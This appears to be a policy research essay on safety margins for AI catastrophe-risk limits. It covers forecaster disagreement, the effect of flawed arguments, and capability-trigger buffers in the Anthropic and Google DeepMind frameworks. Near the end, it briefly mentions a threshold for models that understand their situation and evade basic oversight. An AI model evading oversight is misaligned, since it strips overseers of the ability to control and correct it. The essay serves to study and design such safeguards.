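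Estimates also depend on the format in which people answer. The same discussion covers a survey in which members of the public gave extinction estimates about six orders of magnitude lower in odds ("1 in X") than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller for tournament participants, who had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view, but said the organisers had not thought much about it. Even a much smaller effect could cancel out a tenfold margin. A regulator who sets a limit as "1 in 10,000" should probably ask every developer for its estimate in the same form.

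### Uncertainty within one estimate

Forecasters can also give similar estimates while all being very unsure. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a quantitative risk model, considers AI that enables many more science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it. Under those assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians, but all their forecasts were highly uncertain. The spread of the medians alone would make this estimate look much more precise than it is.

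A larger survey gives figures of roughly the same size. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

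The similarity is mildly reassuring, but people who rely on the same evidence can make the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* checks one step in this reasoning against a randomised trial of how much AI helped people with laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 12% of participants with only the internet to complete three core tasks, and 27% of those who also had mid-2025 AI models. The actual figures were 7% and 5%. Forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it didn't raise it at all. Their forecast for the AI group was about five times too high, even though the event was fairly concrete and in the near future. In this case, the error was on the cautious side.

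Disagreement between forecasters adds to each forecaster's own uncertainty. If each forecaster's estimate has a spread of s₁ and their medians have a spread of s₂, the overall spread is √(s₁² + s₂²), assuming the forecasters are equally credible and equally unsure. When both spreads are one order of magnitude, the overall spread is 1.4 orders of magnitude, and the chance that a tenfold margin is enough drops from 84% to 76%.

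### What quantitative cyber models imply

The most detailed intervals available are for cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. One of the nine covers criminal groups that break into small and medium-sized firms, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. These are its starting values for a world in which criminals get no real help from AI:

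| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom cost per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

With a 6.4% chance of success, the middle values give losses of about $102 million a year.

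If each range is roughly lognormal and the errors are independent, the uncertainty about groups, attempts and damage gives an s of about 0.6. If the errors all go in the same direction, s is nearly 1. Neither figure includes uncertainty about the chance of success. Ransomware is a common crime with years of statistics behind it, so an estimate of the risk of an unprecedented AI catastrophe is unlikely to be more precise than this.

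Adding AI widens the range. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how the ransomware figures would change if criminals had AI that could solve increasingly hard test problems. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each quantity, discussed their answers in a workshop, and then answered again. The researchers drew random samples from one expert's answers at a time and pooled the results, so the final distribution reflects both disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Its mean was above its 75th percentile, which happens in a lognormal distribution only if s is more than about 0.59. The tail also became heavier as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

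The experts did not always judge their own uncertainty well. A forecaster whose best guess is far from everyone else's should arguably give a wider range. Some did, but for others the width of the range had almost no relationship to how far their best guess was from the rest. If experts give ranges that are too narrow, any s a regulator calculates from those ranges will be too small.

The researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer the same questions as several different security specialists. Its estimates of the increase in total risk were lower than the human experts', sometimes by more than a factor of ten. A developer that used simulated experts instead of human ones could therefore use up an entire tenfold margin without doing anything obviously wrong.

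Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models estimate average losses in dollars, but a catastrophe limit requires the probability that losses exceed some very high level. They acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer this kind of probability. They also acknowledge that their method handles extreme events poorly because experts must account for the tail by intuition.

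Companies' own rules help little in estimating s. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, found that leading developers' published cyber thresholds generally lacked explicit probabilities. Like Murray and colleagues, they favour Bayesian networks, diagrams that link uncertain quantities and update all of them when new evidence arrives. But they concede that there is no objective data on intolerable AI risks to check such a network against.

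On this evidence, s = 0.5 looks much too low for a catastrophe estimate. A value of 1 would be reasonable, and even 2 is defensible, given that two groups of well-informed people were still 2.2 orders of magnitude apart after eight weeks of discussion. With s between 1 and 2, multiplying a median estimate by ten would give a 69% to 84% chance of covering the true risk, and the adjusted figure would probably still be below the expected risk.

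### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle is a rare case in which people made very different estimates of a catastrophic risk and later found out roughly who was right. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger loss, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if management were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

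NASA lost two shuttles in 135 missions, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. Because there were only two accidents, the record is statistically compatible with a constant risk from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 20 per mission. The engineers' figure is within that range, while management's is a factor of 200 below its lower end.

A tenfold margin would have raised management's estimate to 1 in 10,000, still about 150 times lower than the actual rate of loss. The same margin would have raised the engineers' estimate to 1 in 10, well above the actual rate.

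Even an estimate of 1 in 10 might not have been too high for the early flights. Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts reassessed the shuttle's past risk using what the agency had since learned about how the vehicle could fail. They put the risk at roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights, falling to about 1 in 90 for the last ones. By that reckoning, management's figure was too low by a factor of about 10,000 when Challenger flew, and the engineers' figure by a factor of about ten.

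If management's errors had been equally likely in either direction, with s = 1, the chance of a miss as large as the one shown by the flight record would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Either the spread was much wider than that or the estimate was biased, and probably both. Asking both groups before the accident would have revealed estimates three orders of magnitude apart, which was reason enough to think that a factor of ten was too small for the lower figure.

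## Would a larger factor solve the problem?

A regulator could use a factor larger than ten. If estimates are typically off by a factor of a hundred, a factor of about 2,000 would cover the true risk 95% of the time. Large factors protect against errors inside a risk model, such as a bad guess at the number of attackers, but they help much less if the whole argument behind the estimate is wrong. If the factor is too large, no honest estimate can meet the limit.

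### When the argument is flawed

Analysts who put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion are assuming that their own reasoning is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the chance of a serious mistake in the reasoning is usually far higher than one in a billion. They write the total probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

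Here X is the catastrophe, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a developer claims a risk of 1 in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under 1 in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the claim. However low the developer's figure goes, the total can't fall below 1 in 100,000 unless someone reduces the chance of a flaw or the risk of catastrophe if there is one.

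The table applies this floor to the running example's limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, for a model that only just passes. All figures except the factor are chances per 100,000 a year. As before, the risk is 1% if the argument is flawed.

| Factor k | Highest estimate that passes | Total risk if 1 argument in 1,000 is flawed | Total risk if 1 in 100 is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
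| 100 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 10.01 |

If 1 argument in 1,000 is flawed, the first factor of ten is well worth having, but another factor of a hundred only halves the remaining risk. If 1 in 100 is flawed, no factor can bring the total within the original limit of 10.

Multiplying the estimate fails in the same way, and it is least useful against the most confident claims of safety. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Multiplying that bound by a billion gives 10⁻³¹, which is still too small to worry about.

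Adding an allowance to the estimate would fit the problem better, because the developer can't shrink the allowance by claiming a lower risk. An allowance of 1 in 100,000 raises the developer's estimate from 3 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, which passes. If 1 argument in 100 is flawed, the allowance is 10 in 100,000 and the total is 13 in 100,000, which fails.

### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious errors is probably higher.

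They also examine a safety analysis for an earlier collider at Brookhaven, which put one kind of disaster at less than 2 in a billion a year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere, over a million times the stated risk. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. Their corrected calculation still gave a tiny risk, so this flaw was harmless, but others have not been. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

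Arguments about AI are unlikely to be more reliable than arguments about physics. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small piece of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. The piece had seven components, so 95% confidence in the whole piece required about 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that developers could reach this, though they note that an argument with several independent lines of support might do better. Even 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance of a flaw, so the risk if the argument is flawed would have to be below 1 in 500 to keep the total under 1 in 10,000.

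That last quantity, the risk if the argument is flawed, is the weakest part of the calculation. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to give it. They argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise an extremely small claimed probability than to lower it, because almost any other value is higher. This argument is stronger for a claim of one in a billion than for a claim of 3 in 100,000, where the true risk could easily be lower.

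People can describe plausible mechanisms by which AI could cause a catastrophe, so the reasoning can restrict AI without forbidding everything. No one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each of two independent arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Independence is hard to get, though. A developer might argue that its model can't plan an attack and that monitoring would catch one anyway. If the model is more capable than the tests suggest, both arguments could fail.

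### What 99% confidence guarantees

Developers could also express their doubt directly, for example by saying they are 99% confident that the risk is below 1 in 100,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out how much such a statement guarantees.

Let p* be the claimed upper limit on the probability of failure and x the doubt, so that the expert is 1 − x confident that the true probability is at most p*. The worst case consistent with this puts all of the confidence exactly at p* and all of the doubt on certain failure. The average is then

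(1 − x) × p* + x × 1 = p* + x − xp*.

With p* = 1 in 100,000 and x = 1%, the bound is 1.001%. Tightening p* tenfold, to 1 in a million, lowers it only to 1.0001%. Guaranteeing the running example's limit of 1 in 10,000 would take more than 99.99% confidence, however small p* is.

This is the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, assuming that catastrophe is certain if the claim is wrong. Bishop and colleagues themselves consider the bound too conservative to be practical when an expert has only prior beliefs to go on. Few people would say that an AI model must cause a catastrophe within the year if its developer's estimate is wrong. Still, the bound shows why a margin on the limit does so little here. Dividing the limit by ten lowers p* but does not change x, which accounts for nearly all of the risk.

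### What a factor of 2,000 would require

In the running example, a factor of 2,000 lowers the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20 million a year. The developer's estimate is 600 times this new limit. It is unclear whether any developer could support an estimate low enough to meet it.

We can't get the evidence from experience. Bishop and colleagues note that a system has to handle about 4,600 representative demands without failure before testers can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. By the same calculation, being 99% confident that the risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 20 million a year would require about 92 million years without one.

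Modelling can't support a larger factor either. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common minimum thresholds from expected harm. They found too little evidence to defend any number for biological risk, and they describe the inputs to their cyber model as illustrative.

A rule that requires a number no evidence can support becomes a ban, or people find a way round it. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had a mild version of this problem in the early 1990s. Its software-based protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts couldn't agree that the evidence was strong enough. According to Bishop and colleagues, a review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant could rely more on a simpler hardware backup. Regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later testing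 supported it. The backup gave them a good reason to relax the requirement, but an AI regulator under pressure might relax one without such a reason.

Proposed limits for AI are much looser. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy ideas from August 2026, suggests as an example that each company should incur less than a 1% existential risk per month. That adds up to about 11% a year, more than a thousand times the running example's limit. The group calls the figure enormously high compared with aviation standards, but thinks companies might find it extremely difficult to meet.

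A stricter limit also takes time to satisfy, even if everyone can measure the risk perfectly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In the main scenario, safety research has to cut the most advanced model's risk by a factor of 57 to meet a monthly cap. This takes at least 17 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, and development may last at most 30 months before a rival could catch up.

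Each halving of the risk takes about 2.9 months, so tightening the cap tenfold raises the minimum time to about 27 months, which leaves almost no time for anything else. A hundredfold tightening raises it to about 37 months, and a 2,000-fold tightening to about 50. Gan took the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments and does not present them as estimates. If safety research is less productive than he assumes, the cap becomes impossible to meet at a smaller factor.

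### The case for a ban

Some people would see nothing wrong with a rule that no developer can meet. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, as they stood in March 2025, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, but spoke only for themselves.

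Collman and colleagues mainly object that companies list the dangers they can foresee, guard against those, and treat the rest as negligible. None of the five companies stated how much risk it would accept after safeguards, or set out a process for estimating it. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that it had not overlooked any substantial threat, but the same document left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues think that not understanding a danger is a reason to assign it more risk. They want companies to publish a figure for total risk that includes unknown dangers, even if it is a guess, and to stop if the figure is too high, which they expect an honest one would be.

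The complaint still applies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's later framework 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because terms such as "acceptable" risk were vague and discretionary.

The scale of the harm strengthens the case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares AI safety arguments with those in older industries, observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite in a conventional risk assessment. Taken literally, that would rule out almost any activity with a conceivable path to disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this worry has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer about AI development as a whole, but it doesn't show that a particular model with an estimated risk of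 3 in 100,000 should be banned.

### False alarms and lost benefits

A very large factor would block many acceptable models. A factor of 2,000, for example, blocks the model in the running example. If the developer's estimate is typically off by a factor of 10 to 100, that model has a 60% to 70% chance of being within the original limit.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest case that such delays are harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. In the simplest model, people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%.

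In the running example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone alive means about 800,000 expected deaths, roughly the number of people who die worldwide in five days. By the same reasoning, if superintelligence really would end those daily deaths, a delay of more than five days to avoid that risk would lose more lives than it saved.

This depends heavily on counting only people who are alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, a loss Bostrom leaves for later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom declines to endorse this viewpoint as the correct one overall. Most individual AI models won't cure ageing, so blocking one usually does much less harm. Even in Bostrom's models, waiting months or years for safety research is often best when the initial risk is high, though he warns that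 a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A large factor doesn't settle this disagreement. If the risk is anywhere near 1% a month, the original limit already forbids the model without any margin. If the risk really is about 3 in 100,000 a year, the benefits should be considered. People who want a ban should argue for one openly rather than impose it through a multiplier that looks technical.

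### Means and percentiles

Instead of using a fixed factor, a regulator could judge the model by the mean (which Bishop and colleagues use) or an upper percentile of the developer's uncertainty distribution.

Whether a model passes can depend on whether the limit applies to the mean or the 95th percentile. Suppose the developer's median estimate is 3 in 100,000 and its typical error is about threefold. The mean is then 6 in 100,000, which passes, and the 95th percentile is 2 in 10,000, which fails. With a typical error of tenfold, the model fails both tests.

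A percentile rule ignores how high the risk could be beyond the percentile. Two developers might each be 95% sure that their risk is below 1 in 10,000. In the remaining 5% of cases, the first thinks the risk would be 2 in 10,000 and the second thinks it would be 10%. Both pass a 95th-percentile test, but the second developer's mean risk is at least 0.5%, fifty times the limit. A limit on the mean would catch this, although the mean is only as reliable as the guess about the worst 5% of cases. Neither rule accounts for a flawed argument unless the assessors include that possibility in the distribution or add an allowance for it.

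### Factors that shrink with evidence

The factor could also start high and fall as evidence accumulates. Bishop and colleagues show how this might work for software. An expert begins with some confidence that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands, and then the system runs without failing. Dividing their worst-case failure probability by 1 in 2,000 gives the factor that the remaining doubt would justify:

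| Demands without failure | Factor if 90% confident at the start | Factor if 99% confident at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201 | 21 |
| 1 | 54 | 6 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 1.15 |

The factor falls quickly because even one success rules out a system that always fails. There is no long record of successes for AI catastrophes, since a year without a catastrophe counts as only one success and the models change in the meantime. But the method could work for parts of a risk model, such as the chance that a filter lets a dangerous request through, because testers can try thousands of requests. These requests would need to resemble real attacks, which is difficult when attackers adapt, and the testers would have to notice every failure.

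A rule of this kind must also specify what happens after a failed test. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to restart the count from zero. If each fix reset the count, a developer could keep patching its filter until it passed by luck.

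Better evidence can also reduce the losses from caution. In Gan's scenario, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years under a policy that has to work even if safety research is weak. If regulators knew that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, the smallest loss from a policy of the same type would be 4.1%.

### Estimates as advice

A regulator could also treat the estimate as advice, which Koessler and colleagues recommend until estimates become more reliable. The extra outside tests they suggest for a model over the limit would help with flawed arguments because, unlike a larger multiplier, an independent check can reduce the chance of a flaw.

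The drawback of an advisory limit is that its margin isn't binding. Koessler and colleagues expect decision-makers to weigh other things alongside the risk estimate, including whether a competitor is about to release a similar model. A company facing that competition could acknowledge a tenfold margin, fail to meet it, and release its model anyway.

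## How does an earlier capability trigger work, and how early is early enough?

A regulator can also leave the estimate and the limit unchanged and put the margin in the capability trigger. Suppose danger begins at the hacking trigger in METR's template, where a model can solve eight-hour problems half the time. The regulator could lower the trigger to four-hour problems, or keep it at eight hours but require safeguards as soon as the developer can no longer rule out that its model has reached that level.

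An earlier capability trigger takes effect before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. Deciding how early is harder, because capability has no natural unit. Developers have mostly used effective compute, which adjusts training computation for better algorithms. A model with four times the effective compute of an older one performs about as well as the older one would have if trained with four times the computation.

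### Lowering the level or ruling it out

A lower trigger level gives a fixed buffer, whereas the buffer in a rule-out trigger shrinks as the developer's tests improve. Suppose the tests typically misjudge capability by a factor of three in effective compute, and the developer must be 95% sure that the model is below the dangerous level. If these errors follow a bell curve in powers of ten, as assumed earlier for risk estimates, safeguards become compulsory at about a seventh of that level. Cutting the typical error to a factor of 1.5 would raise that point to about half the dangerous level, which gives the developer a reason to improve its tests.

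The size of the buffer also depends on how sure the developer has to be. With threefold errors, 90% confidence requires a buffer of about 4, and 99% confidence requires about 15. If a rule only requires developers to "rule it out", whoever reads the test results chooses the confidence level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included a rule-out trigger, which required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level of capability, even with the improvements that outsiders might make using ordinary tools after its release. If it couldn't, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" and upgrade its safeguards. The policy didn't attach a percentage to "unlikely". Anthropic warned that it might be unable to rule out the risk for a long period, even while its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

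The same policy used a lower capability level for one danger, AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would first check whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Only a model that passed would need the full set of tests, because one that failed could not plausibly automate research.

### Converting a factor into a buffer

A buffer is measured in capability or time, so converting a tenfold margin on risk into a buffer requires knowing how fast the risk rises as models improve.

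Let C be a model's effective compute, and let C* be the level at which the risk equals the limit T. Assume that the risk grows as a power b of effective compute:

risk = T × (C/C*)^b.

A regulator who wants a margin of k requires the risk to be at most T/k. Substituting this into the formula gives

(C/C*)^b ≤ 1/k, so C ≤ C*/k^(1/b).

The trigger therefore has to be the dangerous level divided by k^(1/b). If the formula holds and everyone knows b, this is equivalent to multiplying the estimate by k or dividing the limit by k.

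The table shows how much the buffer depends on b. The third column assumes that effective compute grows ninefold a year, an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The ninefold growth comes from tripling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency.

| Power b | Buffer equal to a tenfold factor | Time to grow through that buffer | Factor that a 6× buffer is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
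| 0.5 | 100× | 25 months | 2.4 |
| 1 | 10× | 13 months | 6 |
| 1.66 | 4× | 8 months | 20 |
| 3 | 2.2× | 4 months | 216 |

In the running example, the developer estimates the risk at 30% of the limit. If b is 1, the model has 30% of the effective compute at which the risk would reach the limit. A tenfold margin puts the trigger at 10%, so the model has three times the trigger amount. At ninefold growth a year, the developer would have reached the trigger six months earlier.

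Nobody knows b. There are no past catastrophes to estimate it from, and there are reasonable arguments for very different values. If an attack has four steps, and the chance of completing each one rises in proportion to effective compute, the chance of completing all four rises as the fourth power. A tenfold factor then corresponds to a buffer of only 1.8×. But if the main obstacle is getting materials, or if few people want to carry out the attack, better models might raise the risk quite slowly. The value of b probably differs between biology and hacking, and it may change as models improve.

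The formula also fails if the risk jumps. For example, the yearly risk might stay at 5 in a million until models can do one crucial step in making a weapon, then rise at once to 1 in 1,000. It would pass the tightened limit of 1 in 100,000 and the original limit of 1 in 10,000 at the same moment, so dividing the limit by ten would give no warning. A buffer in capability could still give warning, but only if analysts had a fair idea of where the jump would come.

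Effective compute is also an imperfect measure of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an industry brief, calls raw computing power an imperfect proxy for risk, partly because better algorithms let developers build high-risk systems with less of it. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms but still reduces many abilities to one number, so a model trained heavily on hacking could be far more dangerous than another model with the same effective compute. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on data related to its thresholds, such as coding and science, but called this an open research question.

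### Building a buffer from its parts

A regulator can avoid guessing b by asking how much models will improve before safeguards are in place. Three things can use up the buffer:

- Capability grows between one test and the next. At worst, a model falls just short of the trigger, and nobody tests again until the next scheduled date.
- Capability keeps growing while the developer builds and installs safeguards.
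- The tests may have understated what the model could do all along, which is the elicitation gap.

Each multiplies effective compute, so the buffer is their product:

buffer = growth between tests × growth during installation × elicitation gap.

For example, suppose growth is ninefold a year, tests run every six months, and safeguards take another six months to install. Growth over six months is the square root of nine, or 3. If the elicitation gap is worth a factor of five, which is purely an assumption, the buffer is 3 × 3 × 5 = 45, so the trigger has to be set at 1/45 of the dangerous level.

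If the pace of progress doubles, developers make two years' progress in one, and effective compute grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold in that year. Anthropic makes this calculation in a footnote to its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Effective compute then grows 9-fold in half a year, and the buffer is 9 × 9 × 5 = 405.

More frequent tests or safeguards prepared in advance make the buffer smaller. All of these figures include the fivefold elicitation gap:

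| Tests | Safeguards | Buffer at 9× a year | Buffer at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Six months to install | 45× | 405× |
| Every three months | Six months to install | 26× | 135× |
| Every six months | Ready in advance | 15× | 45× |
| Every three months | Ready in advance | 9× | 15× |

Having safeguards ready helps more than testing twice as often. A developer with safeguards ready could handle the doubled pace with the 45× buffer it would need at the normal pace without them.

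If the elicitation gap is fivefold, twelve months of warning takes a 45× buffer at the normal pace and a 405× buffer at the doubled pace. It may be better to choose a buffer in months and convert it into capability using the latest growth rate, because a fixed multiple goes out of date. If a regulator sets the buffer at 45× and the pace then doubles, the warning falls from twelve months to six, which is enough for the wait between tests or for installing safeguards, but not for both. Underestimating the elicitation gap can shorten the warning even more. If the gap is 20 instead of 5, a 45× buffer gives only about four months at the normal pace.

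The calculation assumes that development continues after the trigger. A company that stops training as soon as its model reaches the trigger doesn't need the middle term, because its models don't improve while it installs safeguards.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's policy set a numerical buffer (Anthropic, 2023). It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic planned to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It designed the tests so that a model would trigger them somewhat before it became dangerous, and aimed for a buffer of 6×.

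The sixfold buffer was larger than the fourfold test interval so that training could continue while evaluators worked. A model that narrowly failed to set off the tests could grow fourfold by the next round, leaving a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 before the dangerous level. At ninefold growth a year, that is about ten weeks, though a large training run might use it up sooner. Anthropic suggested that more dangerous levels might need a test at every doubling, which would leave a factor of three, or six months.

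This was a lot less than 45×, mainly because Anthropic also promised to pause training any model that set off the tests before the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and consider deleting them. If the tests had been too cautious, with a buffer of more than 6×, the company could write new ones, but had to update the policy before resuming training.

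The weak point was the link between the 6× buffer and the test meant to implement it. For dangerous autonomy, Anthropic planned to use tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks would set off the trigger. Anthropic described the 50% mark as a conservative choice that implemented the buffer. But passing half the tasks doesn't by itself mean that a model would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Establishing that would require measuring how the pass rate rises with effective compute and working out what pass rate is dangerous.

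Anthropic's October 2024 review, which is still in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), found that the company hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6× buffer. Anthropic wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

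Version 2 of the policy, published the same month, dropped the 6× figure. According to the changelog in the 2026 policy, Anthropic still aspired to a precise buffer but thought the science of evaluations was too immature to support one. It kept the fourfold test interval and extended the three-month interval to six months, because testing every quarter had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. In place of fixed tests, the company would make a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds, with informal forecasts of how much the model might improve before the next round. If a model was only just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

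Anthropic was right to drop a number it couldn't justify, but it still needed a buffer, because a company that tests every six months has to allow for six months of progress. After version 2 of the policy, the chief executive and the executive in charge of it decided how far below a threshold a model had to be.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind still has an explicit early trigger but no longer states how early it is. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, defined "critical capability levels" at which a model might pose heightened risk without safeguards. It also described "early warning evaluations", which a model should pass before it gets within a 6× increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. The company aimed to test its models at the same intervals.

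A buffer equal to the test interval is just enough to catch a model before it becomes dangerous. If a model falls just short of the warning level on one test, it will be about to reach the critical level by the next, leaving no time to install safeguards. Google DeepMind's approach to this problem was similar to Anthropic's. If safeguards weren't ready, it would pause further development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

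The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has "alert thresholds", which should warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. They can draw on expert judgment as well as test results. The company may test more often or move the thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is no longer adequate.

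However, outsiders no longer have the 6× figure, or any other, to check. The timing of assessments is also looser. The company does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and again for later versions if their capabilities have improved enough to undermine the case for safety. Capabilities can therefore grow between full assessments by however much the next major model improves on the last.

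Google DeepMind may also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Sometimes this will be correct, because a test that was too easy can trigger an alert. But a company that raises the threshold after each alert could use up its whole buffer in small steps that each looked reasonable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the updated framework an improvement overall but notes that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

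The April version also introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower than the critical ones. These are not quite a margin, because they cover smaller harms that could occur at lower levels of ability, such as a chemical attack that is significant but not severe. One of them does contain a rule-out trigger, which applies when a model understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

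### Acting without proof

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The safeguards included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the dangerous capability level, though it had not confirmed this.

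OpenAI did something similar that summer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology, and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition.

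These were good outcomes for a precautionary rule, because both companies had safeguards ready before anyone had shown they were necessary. In a post announcing version 3 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it could put the ASL-3 safeguards in place on its own at a reasonable cost.

The uncertainty remained, however. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests aren't enough to show that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the model tested in a six-month trial has a third of the newest model's effective compute when the trial ends.

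A company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can still install safeguards, but it will have much more trouble persuading others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince governments and other developers, but found that its own uncertainty weakened the case. A lower trigger will probably weaken the case further, because more of the models that reach it will be harmless.

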